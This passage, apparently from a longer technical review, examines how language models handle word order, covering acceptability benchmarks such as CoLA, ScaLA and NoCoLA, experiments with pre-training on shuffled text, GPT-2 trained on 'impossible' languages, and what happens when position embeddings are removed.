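English models can also learn to detect swaps. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa models to spot sentences with two random words swapped, and the models were right about 95% of the time on new sentences, where guessing would give 50%. Two random words are usually some distance apart, so swapping them damages the sentence in two places and is probably easier to notice than swapping adjacent words.

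### How these errors differ from linguists' examples

Some of CoLA's unacceptable sentences look like ScaLA's. A program following Nielsen's rules could produce "Mickey looked up it" by swapping two adjacent words in "Mickey looked it up", and "Maryann should leaving" by deleting "be" from "Maryann should be leaving".

Randomly swapping two words or deleting one would produce the kind of example a linguist writes only by chance, among many cruder errors such as "The cat the mouse". A linguist chooses an example because it isolates one rule. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) gives the CoLA pair "Betsy buttered the toast" and "Betsy buttered at the toast". To reject the second sentence, a classifier needs the information that "butter" takes a direct object, because "Betsy looked at the toast" has the same sequence of word classes and is acceptable. The sequence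 of word classes is often enough to detect a random deletion or swap, as in "The cat chased mouse the", which no choice of nouns and verb would make grammatical.

These edits also cannot produce some of the violations in CoLA. For example, "Kim persuaded it to rain" has no missing or misplaced word.

*NoCoLA* (Jentoft and Samuel, 2023) tests a third kind of error, the mistakes made by people learning Norwegian. It uses learners' essays that native speakers had corrected by hand, with one unacceptable sentence for each mistake. Of its 144,867 sentences, 31.5% are acceptable. The best of 11 fine-tuned models scored an MCC × 100 of 61.0, well below the best Danish ScaLA score, even though the training set had 116,195 sentences. This may be because learners' mistakes are subtler than random swaps and deletions, but the corpus also covers spelling, punctuation and word choice, and some corrections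 probably depend on context that a single sentence lacks.

Jentoft and Samuel also tested the models without fine-tuning, on minimal pairs. Each pair consisted of a corrected sentence and the same sentence with one mistake. They hid each token in turn, recorded the probability the model gave it, and averaged the log probabilities for each sentence. The model was right if the corrected sentence had the higher average.

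Seven models trained on Norwegian or other Scandinavian text preferred the correct sentence in 88 to 93% of pairs with a word-order mistake, compared with 87 to 91% for missing words and 92 to 95% for wrong inflections. The models had therefore already learned in pre-training to recognise most small word-order errors, about as well as missing words.

### Direct tests of CoLA classifiers

Few published studies test a CoLA-trained classifier on sentences with two neighbouring words swapped or one word deleted. BERT accepted 12% of the 2-gram shuffles by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, which are similar but usually move more than one pair of words. Results from ScaLA are not a substitute, because those models were trained on the same kinds of errors that appeared in the test.

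Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, studied how small edits to a sentence affect the internal workings of pre-trained models. They reordered the words of short phrases, turning "He did not go to school yesterday" into "He did not go school to yesterday". They then used the attention weights of a multilingual BERT to build a syntactic tree for each version, linking every word to the one it depends on. The share of correct links hardly changed after these edits, but it fell clearly when they shuffled the whole sentence.

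BERT may still detect the error when the tree barely changes. A reader of "go school to" still connects "school" with "go" and would draw much the same tree. An acceptability classifier also has to detect that the words are in the wrong order for those connections.

### Local and global disruption

One study did apply neighbour swaps to CoLA, along with the other GLUE tasks. Clouâtre and colleagues used three operations, each on words, on subwords and on single characters:

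- **A neighbour flip** goes through the text from left to right and, with a set probability, exchanges the current item with the next. An item can flip several times in a row and travel to the right, as the "T" does when "The" becomes "heT".
- **A phrase shuffle** cuts the text into runs of random length and shuffles the runs. At word level, the average run was between 1.25 and 5 words.
- **A full shuffle** puts all the items in random order.

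They fine-tuned each model on normal text, tested it on the damaged text, and looked for a measure of damage that would predict the model's loss. Their local measure is the overlap in pairs of adjacent characters between the original and damaged text, with spaces counted as characters. For a reordered text, it equals the share of the original pairs that survive. The shuffled "scholar typesetting is The" scores 0.92 because it keeps 23 of 25 pairs.

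Their global measure is the average distance that characters move, as a fraction of the length of the text:

D = (1/k²) × Σ |new position − old position|

The sum runs over all k characters. D is 0 for an untouched text and about 0.5 for one written backwards.

Both measures are easy to calculate for a short sentence, here without capitals or punctuation:

| Change | Result | Character pairs kept | Displacement D | Good English? |
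|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring words flipped | the chased cat the mouse | 1.00 | 0.08 | No |
| All words shuffled | cat the the chased mouse | 0.96 | 0.13 | No |
| Two nouns swapped | the mouse chased the cat | 0.96 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Letters flipped in three words | hte cat chasde the mosue | 0.65 | 0.01 | Yes, apart from the spelling |

Averaged over the GLUE tasks, the models' scores followed the local measure closely and the global one only weakly. For example, shuffling all the subwords affected the GLUE score about as much as flipping 10% of the characters. Both left similar numbers of character pairs intact, although the shuffle moved the characters much further.

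Character flips also break words into unfamiliar tokens, which could have explained the result. Clouâtre and colleagues therefore tested models that read single characters, and the local measure still predicted the drop in performance better than displacement did.

"Local" unusually refers to adjacent characters here. Most such pairs are inside words, so the measure mainly records whether the words are intact. The finding shows that GLUE models depend far more on recognisable words than on their order. It does not show that the order of neighbouring words matters more than the order of distant ones.

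### Why CoLA does not fit the local measure

This account does not easily explain results on CoLA. A full word shuffle leaves about nine in ten character pairs intact, yet Pham and colleagues found that it cut their CoLA classifiers' accuracy from 100% to 50.69%, close to guessing. In the table above, swapping "cat" and "chased" preserves every character pair but makes the sentence unacceptable. Swapping the nouns leaves the sentence acceptable, even though both measures rate it as more damaged.

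Clouâtre and colleagues nevertheless report that their conclusion holds for every GLUE task individually. The two results are compatible because Clouâtre and colleagues used a rank correlation, which measures how consistently scores fall as the damage rises, but not how far they fall. When Pham and colleagues shuffled runs of three words, two words and one word, accuracy on both CoLA and QNLI fell each time the runs got shorter, so both have a perfect rank correlation with run length. But the one-word shuffle removed nearly all of the CoLA classifiers' advantage over guessing and only about a fifth of the advantage on QNLI.

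For pre-trained models, Clouâtre and colleagues report results on individual tasks only as rank correlations, so they don't show how much the CoLA score drops after a few neighbour flips, which would be the most useful number here. That number would still need careful interpretation, because they kept the original labels even though most flips make an acceptable sentence unacceptable.

A weak correlation can mislead as well. The team also trained a transformer on each task without pre-training, and its CoLA score barely correlated with the damage to the sentences because it was close to zero even on intact ones and had little room to fall.

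Counting how many pairs of neighbouring words survive a swap does not reliably show whether the new sentence is acceptable. The count works for "The cat chased the mouse", where the acceptable swap "The mouse chased the cat" keeps three of the four pairs and the unacceptable "The chased cat the mouse" keeps only one. But "The dog own the boys" also keeps three of the four pairs in "The boys own the dog", and it is unacceptable because the new pair, "dog own", breaks subject-verb agreement.

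## Pre-training on shuffled text

Almost all the classifiers described so far were pre-trained on a large corpus in normal word order, then tested on altered sentences. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pre-trained RoBERTa on sentences with shuffled words, then fine-tuned and tested it on normal ones. Such a model can learn about English word order only from the fine-tuning examples or from traces of order that survive the shuffling.

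The team wanted to know why masked language models do so well on language tasks. One explanation is that the models learn grammar in pre-training. Another is that they mainly learn which words tend to occur together, which they could also learn from shuffled sentences.

### The shuffled corpora

The team trained the smaller version of RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, on 16 gigabytes of text from books and the English Wikipedia. In the 1-gram version of the corpus, no word could stay in its original place. For a sentence of five different words, 44 of the 120 possible orders meet this condition. The team shuffled each sentence once and used the same shuffled order throughout training.

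For longer n-grams, a program picked runs of n words at random and joined each run into one unit until no more runs would fit. It then shuffled the units and the leftover words, again making sure that none kept its original position. With n = 4, "The old cat chased a mouse" might become the three pieces "The", "old cat chased a" and "mouse". Only two orders move all three pieces, "old cat chased a mouse The" and "mouse The old cat chased a".

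Several controls show what a model can do with less information:

- **Wider shuffle:** the team mixed the words of several neighbouring sentences, up to 512 tokens at a time.
- **Random words:** they drew words from the whole corpus according to their frequency, so the text had no information about which words occur together.
- **No pre-training:** they fine-tuned a RoBERTa that still had its random starting weights.

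They fine-tuned every model on normal text from GLUE and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. A PAWS classifier has to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing, and swapping two words can change the meaning. The table shows accuracy for every task except CoLA, where it shows MCC × 100 and the standard deviation over five fine-tuning runs.

| Pre-training text | QNLI | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | MRPC | MNLI | PAWS | CoLA |
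|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.5 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 52.45 ± 21 |
| 4-grams shuffled | 91.7 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 94.3 | 35.25 ± 32 |
| 3-grams shuffled | 91.6 | 69.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 40.78 ± 23 |
| 2-grams shuffled | 90.5 | 70.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 50.83 ± 5.8 |
| 1-grams shuffled | 89.1 | 68.5 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 31.08 ± 10 |
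| Wider shuffle | 85.0 | 56.1 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 12.54 ± 5.6 |
| Random words | 66.9 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 58.6 | 0.92 ± 2.1 |
| None | 62.2 | 53.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 56.6 | 8.06 ± 1.6 |

On the seven tasks scored by accuracy, the 1-gram model averaged only 3.3 points below the normal one, while the random-words model was about 18 points below. Most of the benefit of pre-training for these tasks therefore comes from learning which words share a sentence. A model needs position embeddings to get this benefit, since one pre-trained on normal text without them did about as badly as the random-words model.

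Accuracy understates the loss because guessing already scores 50% on most of these tasks. The 1-gram model lost less than 1% of the normal model's advantage over guessing on QQP, about 7 or 8% on QNLI, SST-2, MRPC and MNLI, 11% on PAWS and 22% on RTE. (The paper gives 7% for RTE, but it subtracts the guessing rate as 0.5 rather than 50 from scores written as percentages.) On CoLA, where guessing scores 0, the model lost 41% of the advantage.

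### What the CoLA scores can support

The 41% is far less certain than the other figures. The gap between the normal and 1-gram models on CoLA is 21.4 points, with a standard error of about 10.5. With only five runs per model, that gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Failed fine-tuning runs probably cause much of the spread. Warstadt and Bowman excluded five BERT runs with an MCC of 0, and the figures here are consistent with similar failures. Three runs scoring near 59 and two scoring 0 would give exactly the 4-gram model's mean and standard deviation. Four runs near 51 and one at 0 would nearly give the 3-gram model's. The normal model must also have had at least one very low score, since a RoBERTa of this size rarely scores much above 64 on CoLA.

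The averages therefore combine how well successful runs performed with how often runs failed. The closeness of 50.83 to 52.45 doesn't show that shuffling pairs of words is harmless. Nor do the averages show that the 2-gram model is better than the 4-gram model, whose successful runs may well have been better.

Failed runs are a less convincing explanation for the 1-gram model's low score, because its scores varied less. Given its mean and standard deviation, none of its five runs can have scored much above 50. But a second version of this model casts doubt on the low score. In the original experiment, Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length generally received the same new order. A model might have learned to undo such a regular shuffle, so they built another 1-gram corpus with varied seeds to check.

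The CoLA score rose from 31.07 to 50.14, a change nearly as large as the original gap between normal and shuffled pre-training. The team suggests that the models' different starting weights may have caused the rise. Scores on the other tasks hardly changed, apart from a gain of 2.3 points on PAWS.

These results show that pre-training on shuffled sentences is much better for CoLA than pre-training on random words. Even the lower 1-gram score, 31, is far above the random-word score of 0.92. The results don't establish how much shuffled pre-training lowers a CoLA score, or how the four n-gram models rank.

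### Judging by words or by order

A CoLA score of 31 could come from some use of word order or from clues in the words alone. To help separate the two, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences, the test sentences, both or neither, always keeping the original labels. Scores are MCC × 100.

| Fine-tuning sentences | Test sentences | Normal pre-training | 1-gram pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
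| Normal | Normal | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| Normal | Shuffled | 4.8 | 23.1 |
| Shuffled | Normal | 0.0 | 24.5 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 1.4 | 22.4 |

The normally pre-trained classifier scores close to 0 in the second row, as it should. A good classifier should reject nearly every shuffled sentence, whatever its original label.

The 1-gram classifier fails the test because it keeps about three quarters of its score on scrambled sentences. A classifier that rejected every scrambled sentence would score 0, so this one must accept a fair number of them, and more often when the original was acceptable. It apparently classifies CoLA sentences mainly by which words they contain. The two classifiers therefore differ more than one would infer from their scores on normal sentences. The test does not include the second 1-gram model, which scored 50 and may have relied more on word order.

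Fine-tuning on shuffled sentences did little harm on some tasks. The normally pre-trained model still reached 89.3% on normal QNLI examples and 83.0% on MNLI, but it fell to 72.0% on PAWS and 57.9% on RTE. On CoLA it scored 0.0 with a standard deviation of 0.0, which almost certainly means it gave every sentence the same answer in all five runs.

This outcome is likely because about 70% of the scrambled training sentences are still labelled "acceptable". If a model cannot find clues in the words, it can do no better than label every sentence acceptable.

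The 1-gram model scored 24.5 after the same fine-tuning, although with a standard deviation of 13.6. It also did better than the normal model on RTE and MRPC. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because a normally pre-trained model represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from shuffled sentences does not carry over to normal ones. The 1-gram model, they suggest, represents the two more similarly and can apply what it has learned.

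That explanation fits MNLI, where the normal model's accuracy on shuffled test examples rose from 68% to 80% when the fine-tuning examples were shuffled too. It does not fully explain the CoLA result. In the last row of the table, the fine-tuning and test sentences are both shuffled, so there is no mismatch between them, yet the normal model scored only 1.4. It seems to have had trouble learning from the shuffled sentences. Hessel and Schofield's RoBERTa scored 10.4 in the same situation, so the difficulty also depends on the details of training.

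### Trained probes and direct tests

A model can learn word order from labelled examples during fine-tuning. To find out what the models had learned before fine-tuning, the team examined them in two ways without changing their weights.

The team first trained probes on the models' vectors. One probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. It was right for 80.4% of words with the normal model, 78.2% with the 2-gram model and 69.3% with the 1-gram model. But it was also right for 74.2% with the random-words model, which had seen no real sentences. The probe must therefore have learned much of the task from its own 12,543 training sentences. When the team put a more powerful parser on top of the models, accuracy was nearly the same for normal text (90.9%), 1-grams (91.2%) and random words (90.5%).

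Another probe is closer to an acceptability judgement, because it has to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Chance accuracy is 50%. The probe reached 81.8% with the normal model, 75 to 77% with the 2-, 3- and 4-gram models, 58.4% with the 1-gram model and 57.4% with the random-words model. Models pre-trained on text that kept short runs of words intact could evidently recognise most swaps, but the 1-gram model had learned almost nothing useful for this task.

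Second, the team tested the models without further training. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". The team hid the verb in sentences like this and compared the probabilities each model assigned to its singular and plural forms. A model was right if it gave the correct form the higher probability.

| Pre-training text | Wikipedia sentences (Linzen and colleagues) | Constructed pairs (Marvin and Linzen) |
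|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.17 | 88.05 |
| 4-grams shuffled | 66.93 | 70.66 |
| 3-grams shuffled | 64.60 | 73.82 |
| 2-grams shuffled | 61.27 | 73.95 |
| 1-grams shuffled | 58.96 | 70.69 |
| Random words | 65.36 | 50.10 |

The fall from 91.17% to 58.96% is much larger than any loss in GLUE accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so the 1-gram model lost nearly four fifths of the normal model's advantage over chance. Even the 4-gram model, which nearly matched the normal one on the parsing probe, did badly here.

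On Wikipedia sentences with one misleading noun, the normal model gave the correct verb a probability about 25 percentage points higher than the wrong one, while the 1-gram model's difference was less than a tenth of a point. The 1-gram model gave both forms a very low probability, so small random differences decided many of its answers. This helps explain how the random-words model could score higher.

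On a third set of agreement sentences, made partly of nonsense, the normal and 1-gram models scored about the same (68.7% and 68.1%). The standard deviations were 11.6 and 14.4 points, so this result is too noisy to be strong evidence.

Agreement tests are better evidence than trained probes of what a model learned in pre-training, because they involve no training on the answers. They show that pre-training on shuffled text leaves large gaps in a model's knowledge of grammar, even when its scores after fine-tuning look almost normal.

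The team also measured how quickly each model learned from labelled examples. Normal pre-training helped most when examples were few, and its advantage was especially large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. On PAWS, most of the advantage disappeared with more fine-tuning, so a model can apparently learn the order information it needs for that task from enough labelled pairs.

### How some order survives

Shuffling the words of a corpus leaves some trace of their order. Ravishankar and colleagues examined the released models from this experiment and found three ways information about order could remain.

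The first comes from subwords. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and only then split them into tokens. If "rechased" becomes "re" and "chased", the two tokens stay adjacent and in order wherever the shuffle puts the word. Across billions of words, the model learns from these pairs that a token in position 8 often belongs with the one in position 9. Its position embeddings then come to represent distance, even though the sentences are scrambled.

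The second is chance, since a random shuffle leaves about one pair of neighbouring words intact on average, however long the sentence is. In a sentence of n different words, each of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs has a 1/n probability of staying together in the same order, so the expected number of intact pairs is (n − 1)/n. On average, a fifth of the pairs survive in a five-word sentence but only about 3% in a 30-word sentence, so short sentences supply many genuine pairs.

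The third is sentence length. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences, so a word gives some information about how far away the end of the sentence is, even when the words are in random order.

To test these ideas, the team trained very small RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences and compared their position embeddings. Shuffling words before splitting them into pieces produced a clear pattern related to distance. Shuffling after the split separated pieces of the same word and weakened the pattern without removing it. The pattern disappeared when the team filled the sentences with words drawn at random from the corpus, but returned when they drew the words for short and long sentences from different distributions, so sentence length alone can provide some information.

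The small models show where order information can enter, but they were too small to fine-tune usefully. It is therefore still unknown how many points of RoBERTa's CoLA score depend on intact subwords.

### Testing for order information

Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the full-sized models for order information. One probe used the final vectors of two words from a normal sentence to predict which word came first. Another predicted a word's position in the sentence. The researchers scored the second probe by R², the share of the variation in position that it explained.

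| | Which word comes first, 2,000 examples | Which word comes first, 10,000 examples | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pre-training | 81.5% | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| 1-gram pre-training | 66.0% | 71.8% | 0.60 |

A model without position embeddings stayed at about 50% on the first test and 0.03 on the second. The team concludes that shuffled models contain substantial information about the original word order.

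That conclusion needs a qualification. If the models received these sentences in their normal order, the position embeddings already encoded each word's position. A probe can then succeed using only the position information that the network passes on to its last layer, without any information about which orders are good English. To test whether the model has that information, an experimenter would have to give it scrambled sentences and have it predict the original order.

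The result still matters for fine-tuning, because a network that represents word positions can learn from normal CoLA sentences how order affects acceptability, while one without positions cannot. Consistent with this, the 1-gram model tends to attend to neighbouring tokens from the first layer onwards, and the model without position embeddings does so much less.

### Larger losses outside GLUE

The second part of the reply concerns the choice of tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande. The table shows accuracy or F1, a related measure that also runs from 0 to 100.

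| Task | What the model has to do | Normal | 4-grams | 1-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Answer questions about a paragraph | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 |
| WiC | Decide if a word has the same sense twice | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| WinoGrande | Work out which person or thing is meant | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 |
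| CommitmentBank | Decide if a writer is committed to a claim | 88.2 | 87.9 | 79.7 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a name missing from a news summary | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 |

The 1-gram model lost an average of 1.75 points on MultiRC and COPA, and 8.1 points on the other six tasks. On WinoGrande, for example, the normal model scored 12.9 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the 1-gram model lost more than half of that advantage. WinoGrande's developers had filtered out examples that a model could solve from word associations alone, and ReCoRD's developers had done something similar. To solve the remaining examples, a model often has to know who did what to whom.

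The small loss on COPA is weak evidence that the task doesn't need word order. The normal model scored only 61.6, which is close to chance, so its score had little room to fall.

The losses on these tasks are consistent with the GLUE results. Sinha and colleagues showed that a model can score well on most of GLUE without reading a normal sentence in pre-training. In their reply, Ravishankar and colleagues showed that the shuffled corpus still contained order information and that the finding does not extend to tasks with fewer shortcuts. Both teams treat the CoLA scores with caution, and Ravishankar and colleagues leave them out of their GLUE averages because the scores vary so much between runs.

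Not every task outside GLUE shows such losses. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the shuffled models on word analogies and found only slight differences from normal pre-training, some of them gains. Even the model trained on random words scored close to the normal one, but the model without position embeddings did much worse.

### GPT-2 and "impossible" languages

A separate series of experiments tests whether a language model can learn a scrambled language, and how its progress compares with that of a model learning English. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* in 2023 that large language models cannot distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. If they are right, the models should learn both equally well.

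Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this with the smallest version of GPT-2. They started with a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears, and changed it in different ways to create a set of impossible languages. For each one they trained GPT-2 from scratch and measured its perplexity on new sentences of the same language. The main types were these:

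- **Random shuffle:** every sentence gets a new random order.
- **Fixed shuffle:** all sentences with the same number of tokens get the same new order.
- **Local shuffle:** a fixed reordering applies within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens.
- **Even-odd:** every second token comes first, then the rest, so "The cat chased the mouse" becomes "The chased mouse cat the".
- **Reversal:** all or part of the sentence runs backwards.
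- **Counting rule:** a marker for the verb's number stands four words or tokens after the verb.

Unlike Sinha and colleagues, they shuffled tokens, so the pieces of a word did not stay together.

GPT-2 had the highest perplexity on the random shuffle, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, where larger windows led to higher perplexity. Its perplexity was lowest on normal English throughout training. Perplexity on the reversed languages was much closer to that of their control, and the gap was smaller still for the languages with counting rules.

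The random shuffle is weak evidence about learning, because even a perfect model would do worse on it. No model can predict which of the 120 possible orders of five different words will appear. A fixed shuffle is a fairer test, because each scrambled sentence corresponds to exactly one English sentence of the same length, and a perfect model could give both the same probability. Any gap in perplexity between the fixed shuffle and English therefore reflects a difficulty in learning.

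That difficulty probably arises because shuffling separates words that help to predict each other. In English these words usually stand close together, a property Kallini and colleagues call information locality. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertain the next symbol is given only the few symbols before it. Transformers and recurrent networks both had more trouble with languages in which this uncertainty was high. A fixed shuffle also depends on the length of the sentence, which is not available to a causal model until the sentence ends.

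Perplexity doesn't show whether a model has learned a specific rule, so the team looked more closely at the counting rules. In the control language, "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", where S marks a singular verb. In one impossible version, S comes four words after the verb, following "bookshelf". The model trained on the control language predicted the marker best and had the highest surprisal when it was missing. This test resembles an acceptability judgement on a minimal pair, although the rule belongs to an invented language.

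The other two models learned to expect the marker in roughly the right place. The team swapped internal vectors between sentences with singular and plural subjects and found that all three models stored the subject's number in similar places. The control model reached nearly perfect results sooner, after about 1,500 training steps. GPT-2 can therefore learn a counting rule, but it learns the more natural rule faster.

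### Replies and larger models

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (*Anything Goes?*, 2025) repeated the English experiments with a tenth of the text and found exactly the same ranking of languages. They also found that most natural languages were easier for GPT-2 to learn than their scrambled versions.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including English, and on six altered versions of each. GPT-2 learned the natural version more easily in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It learned fully reversed English slightly more easily than its control.

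Part of the disagreement is about which changes to include. Swapping the two tokens in every pair made a language harder in eight of nine cases, in agreement with Kallini and colleagues. The natural version was easier in only two of nine cases for full reversal, and in only two when the change exchanged the first and third tokens of each sentence. That exchange leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so a large difference was unlikely. Counting cases also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

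Ziv and colleagues also trained their models differently, using whole words instead of subwords, taking their text from Wikipedia and not raising the learning rate gradually at the start. They acknowledge that such choices could affect the result, but argue that a real preference for human language should not be so fragile. That is a fair objection to broad claims about human-like learning, but it matters less for the narrower finding that heavy shuffling slows GPT-2's learning.

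Later studies mostly found English easier for models to learn. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports this for comparisons with whole-sentence reversal and with a rule that places negation according to whether the word count is odd or even. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), natural language was easier for every model tested than a fixed shuffle, a full reversal or a counting rule.

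Several critics dispute what these results mean. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that "word salads" break too many rules at once to isolate a model's grasp of syntax. *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) makes its objection in its title. Linguists hold that human grammar depends on constituents, which are phrases such as "his very messy bookshelf". But the control rule places its marker directly after the verb, which a model can learn without recognising any phrase. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) disputes that slow learning of fixed shuffles is a problem for Chomsky.

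GPT-2 is also much smaller than current models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters on the same kinds of altered English. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on its control.

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
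|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words later | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, and can therefore master impossible languages. The gaps shrink as models grow for most changes that a model could in principle reverse. But for the fixed shuffle, the gap stayed at about 22% from the 0.5-billion-parameter to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen and fell only at 14 billion.

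With the random shuffle, the gap instead grows with model size. That language has no rule to learn, so a larger model cannot compensate for the disorder. Its predictions improve more on normal English, where it can use word order.

Llama and Qwen also differ from Kallini and colleagues' GPT-2 in both size and prior training. GPT-2 was trained from scratch, whereas Llama and Qwen had been trained on trillions of tokens of mostly normal text before they were trained on any altered English. They could learn a fixed shuffle as a new arrangement of a language they had already learned, which is easier than learning the scrambled language from nothing.

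## Removing or replacing the position embeddings

BERT and RoBERTa get all their information about word order from position embeddings. Removing these embeddings does not change the sentence, so the correct acceptability judgement stays the same. The results are therefore easier to interpret than those from shuffled sentences, because shuffling usually changes the correct judgement.

### Why an encoder without positions ignores order

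A short proof, given by Dufter and colleagues, shows that an encoder without position information must treat every order of the same tokens alike. Let X be the input table, with one row for each token, including the classification token CLS. Multiplying X by a permutation matrix Π puts its rows in a new order. Let S = QKᵀ / √dₖ be the table of attention scores for the original order. Then:

1. The layer computes each query, key and value from a single token, so the new tables are ΠQ, ΠK and ΠV.
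2. The new scores are (ΠQ)(ΠK)ᵀ / √dₖ = ΠSΠᵀ, which is the old table with its rows and columns reordered.
3. The softmax works on one row at a time, and the order of the entries in a row makes no difference to their weights. The new weights are therefore Π softmax(S) Πᵀ.
4. The output is Π softmax(S) Πᵀ ΠV = Π softmax(S) V, because ΠᵀΠ is the identity matrix.

Without position embeddings, reordering the input tokens only reorders the rows of the attention output. Every other operation in the layer acts on each token separately with the same weights, so the layer's output is also just reordered, and the same is true of each later layer. The CLS token therefore ends up with the same vector whatever the word order. The acceptability judgement depends only on that vector, so it can't change either.

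Step 2 fails if the model uses relative or rotary encodings, because the scores then depend on the tokens' positions. It also fails in a causal model, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, Cirrincione (2026) states the result too broadly, for any transformer without a positional signal, although his proof assumes that no mask restricts attention.

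The proof implies that an encoder without position information must give the same label to all five word orders that Warstadt and colleagues used to test the first CoLA classifiers. Only "Bo read the book" is acceptable, and the other four, such as "Read Bo the book", are not. An encoder that labels all five unacceptable therefore has 80% accuracy.

The full test has 100 such sets. Suppose the encoder accepts every order in k of the sets and rejects every order in the rest. It then accepts k good sentences and 4k bad ones, and rejects 100 − k good sentences and 400 − 4k bad ones. The numerator of the MCC is

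k(400 − 4k) − 4k(100 − k) = 0

The MCC is therefore 0 for every k. Accuracy is (400 − 3k)/500, which is highest when the encoder rejects everything. All the recurrent classifiers from 2018 did better on the same test.

CoLA is a less severe test of word order, because few of its sentences are reorderings of one another. An encoder without position information can score above 0 on it by learning which words tend to appear in unacceptable sentences.

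### RoBERTa without position embeddings

In their study of shuffled pre-training, Sinha and colleagues also pre-trained a RoBERTa on normal text without position embeddings, then fine-tuned it without them. The table compares it with two models that had position embeddings, one fine-tuned from random weights and the other pre-trained on sentences with all their words shuffled. CoLA scores are MCC × 100 and the rest are accuracies.

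| | CoLA | QQP | SST-2 | QNLI | MRPC | MNLI | PAWS | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No positions, normal text | 2.37 ± 3.2 | 87.78 | 83.21 | 77.59 | 72.78 | 63.35 | 57.22 | 54.78 |
| Positions, no pre-training | 8.06 ± 1.6 | 81.53 | 82.0 | 62.17 | 70.32 | 65.70 | 56.62 | 52.97 |
| Positions, shuffled text | 31.08 ± 10 | 91.0 | 90.41 | 89.05 | 86.06 | 82.64 | 89.69 | 68.48 |

The model without positions performed reasonably well on QQP and SST-2 but had almost no success on CoLA. Several of its five CoLA runs may have given every sentence the same answer, since three scores of 0 and two near 6 would produce this mean and standard deviation.

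The pre-trained model scored only 1.2 points higher on SST-2 than the model that started from random weights, and it did worse on MNLI and CoLA. A score of 83 on SST-2 does not show that pre-training succeeded, because fine-tuning an untrained network on the labelled film reviews gets close to it.

The untrained model had position embeddings, but its score of 8.06 on CoLA does not have to come from word order, because the 2018 bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 6.3 and 9.6 on the two CoLA test sets.

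RoBERTa also lacks the vector that BERT uses to mark which of two sentences a token belongs to. Without positions, it receives a pair of sentences as a single bag of words. This may explain some of the poor results on MNLI and RTE, where it matters which sentence is supposed to imply the other. Duplicate questions are easier to detect, because many words occur twice in a pair of duplicates.

Ravishankar and colleagues tested the same model outside GLUE. On ReCoRD, which involves filling in a missing name, it scored 23.8, compared with 61.1 for the model trained on shuffled text. On WinoGrande it reached 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

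### Identical masks

The model trained on shuffled text had no natural word order to learn from, yet it did far better than the model trained on normal text without position embeddings. Sinha and colleagues conclude that position embeddings are critical for learning even when the word order is unnatural. This is probably because of how masked language models learn.

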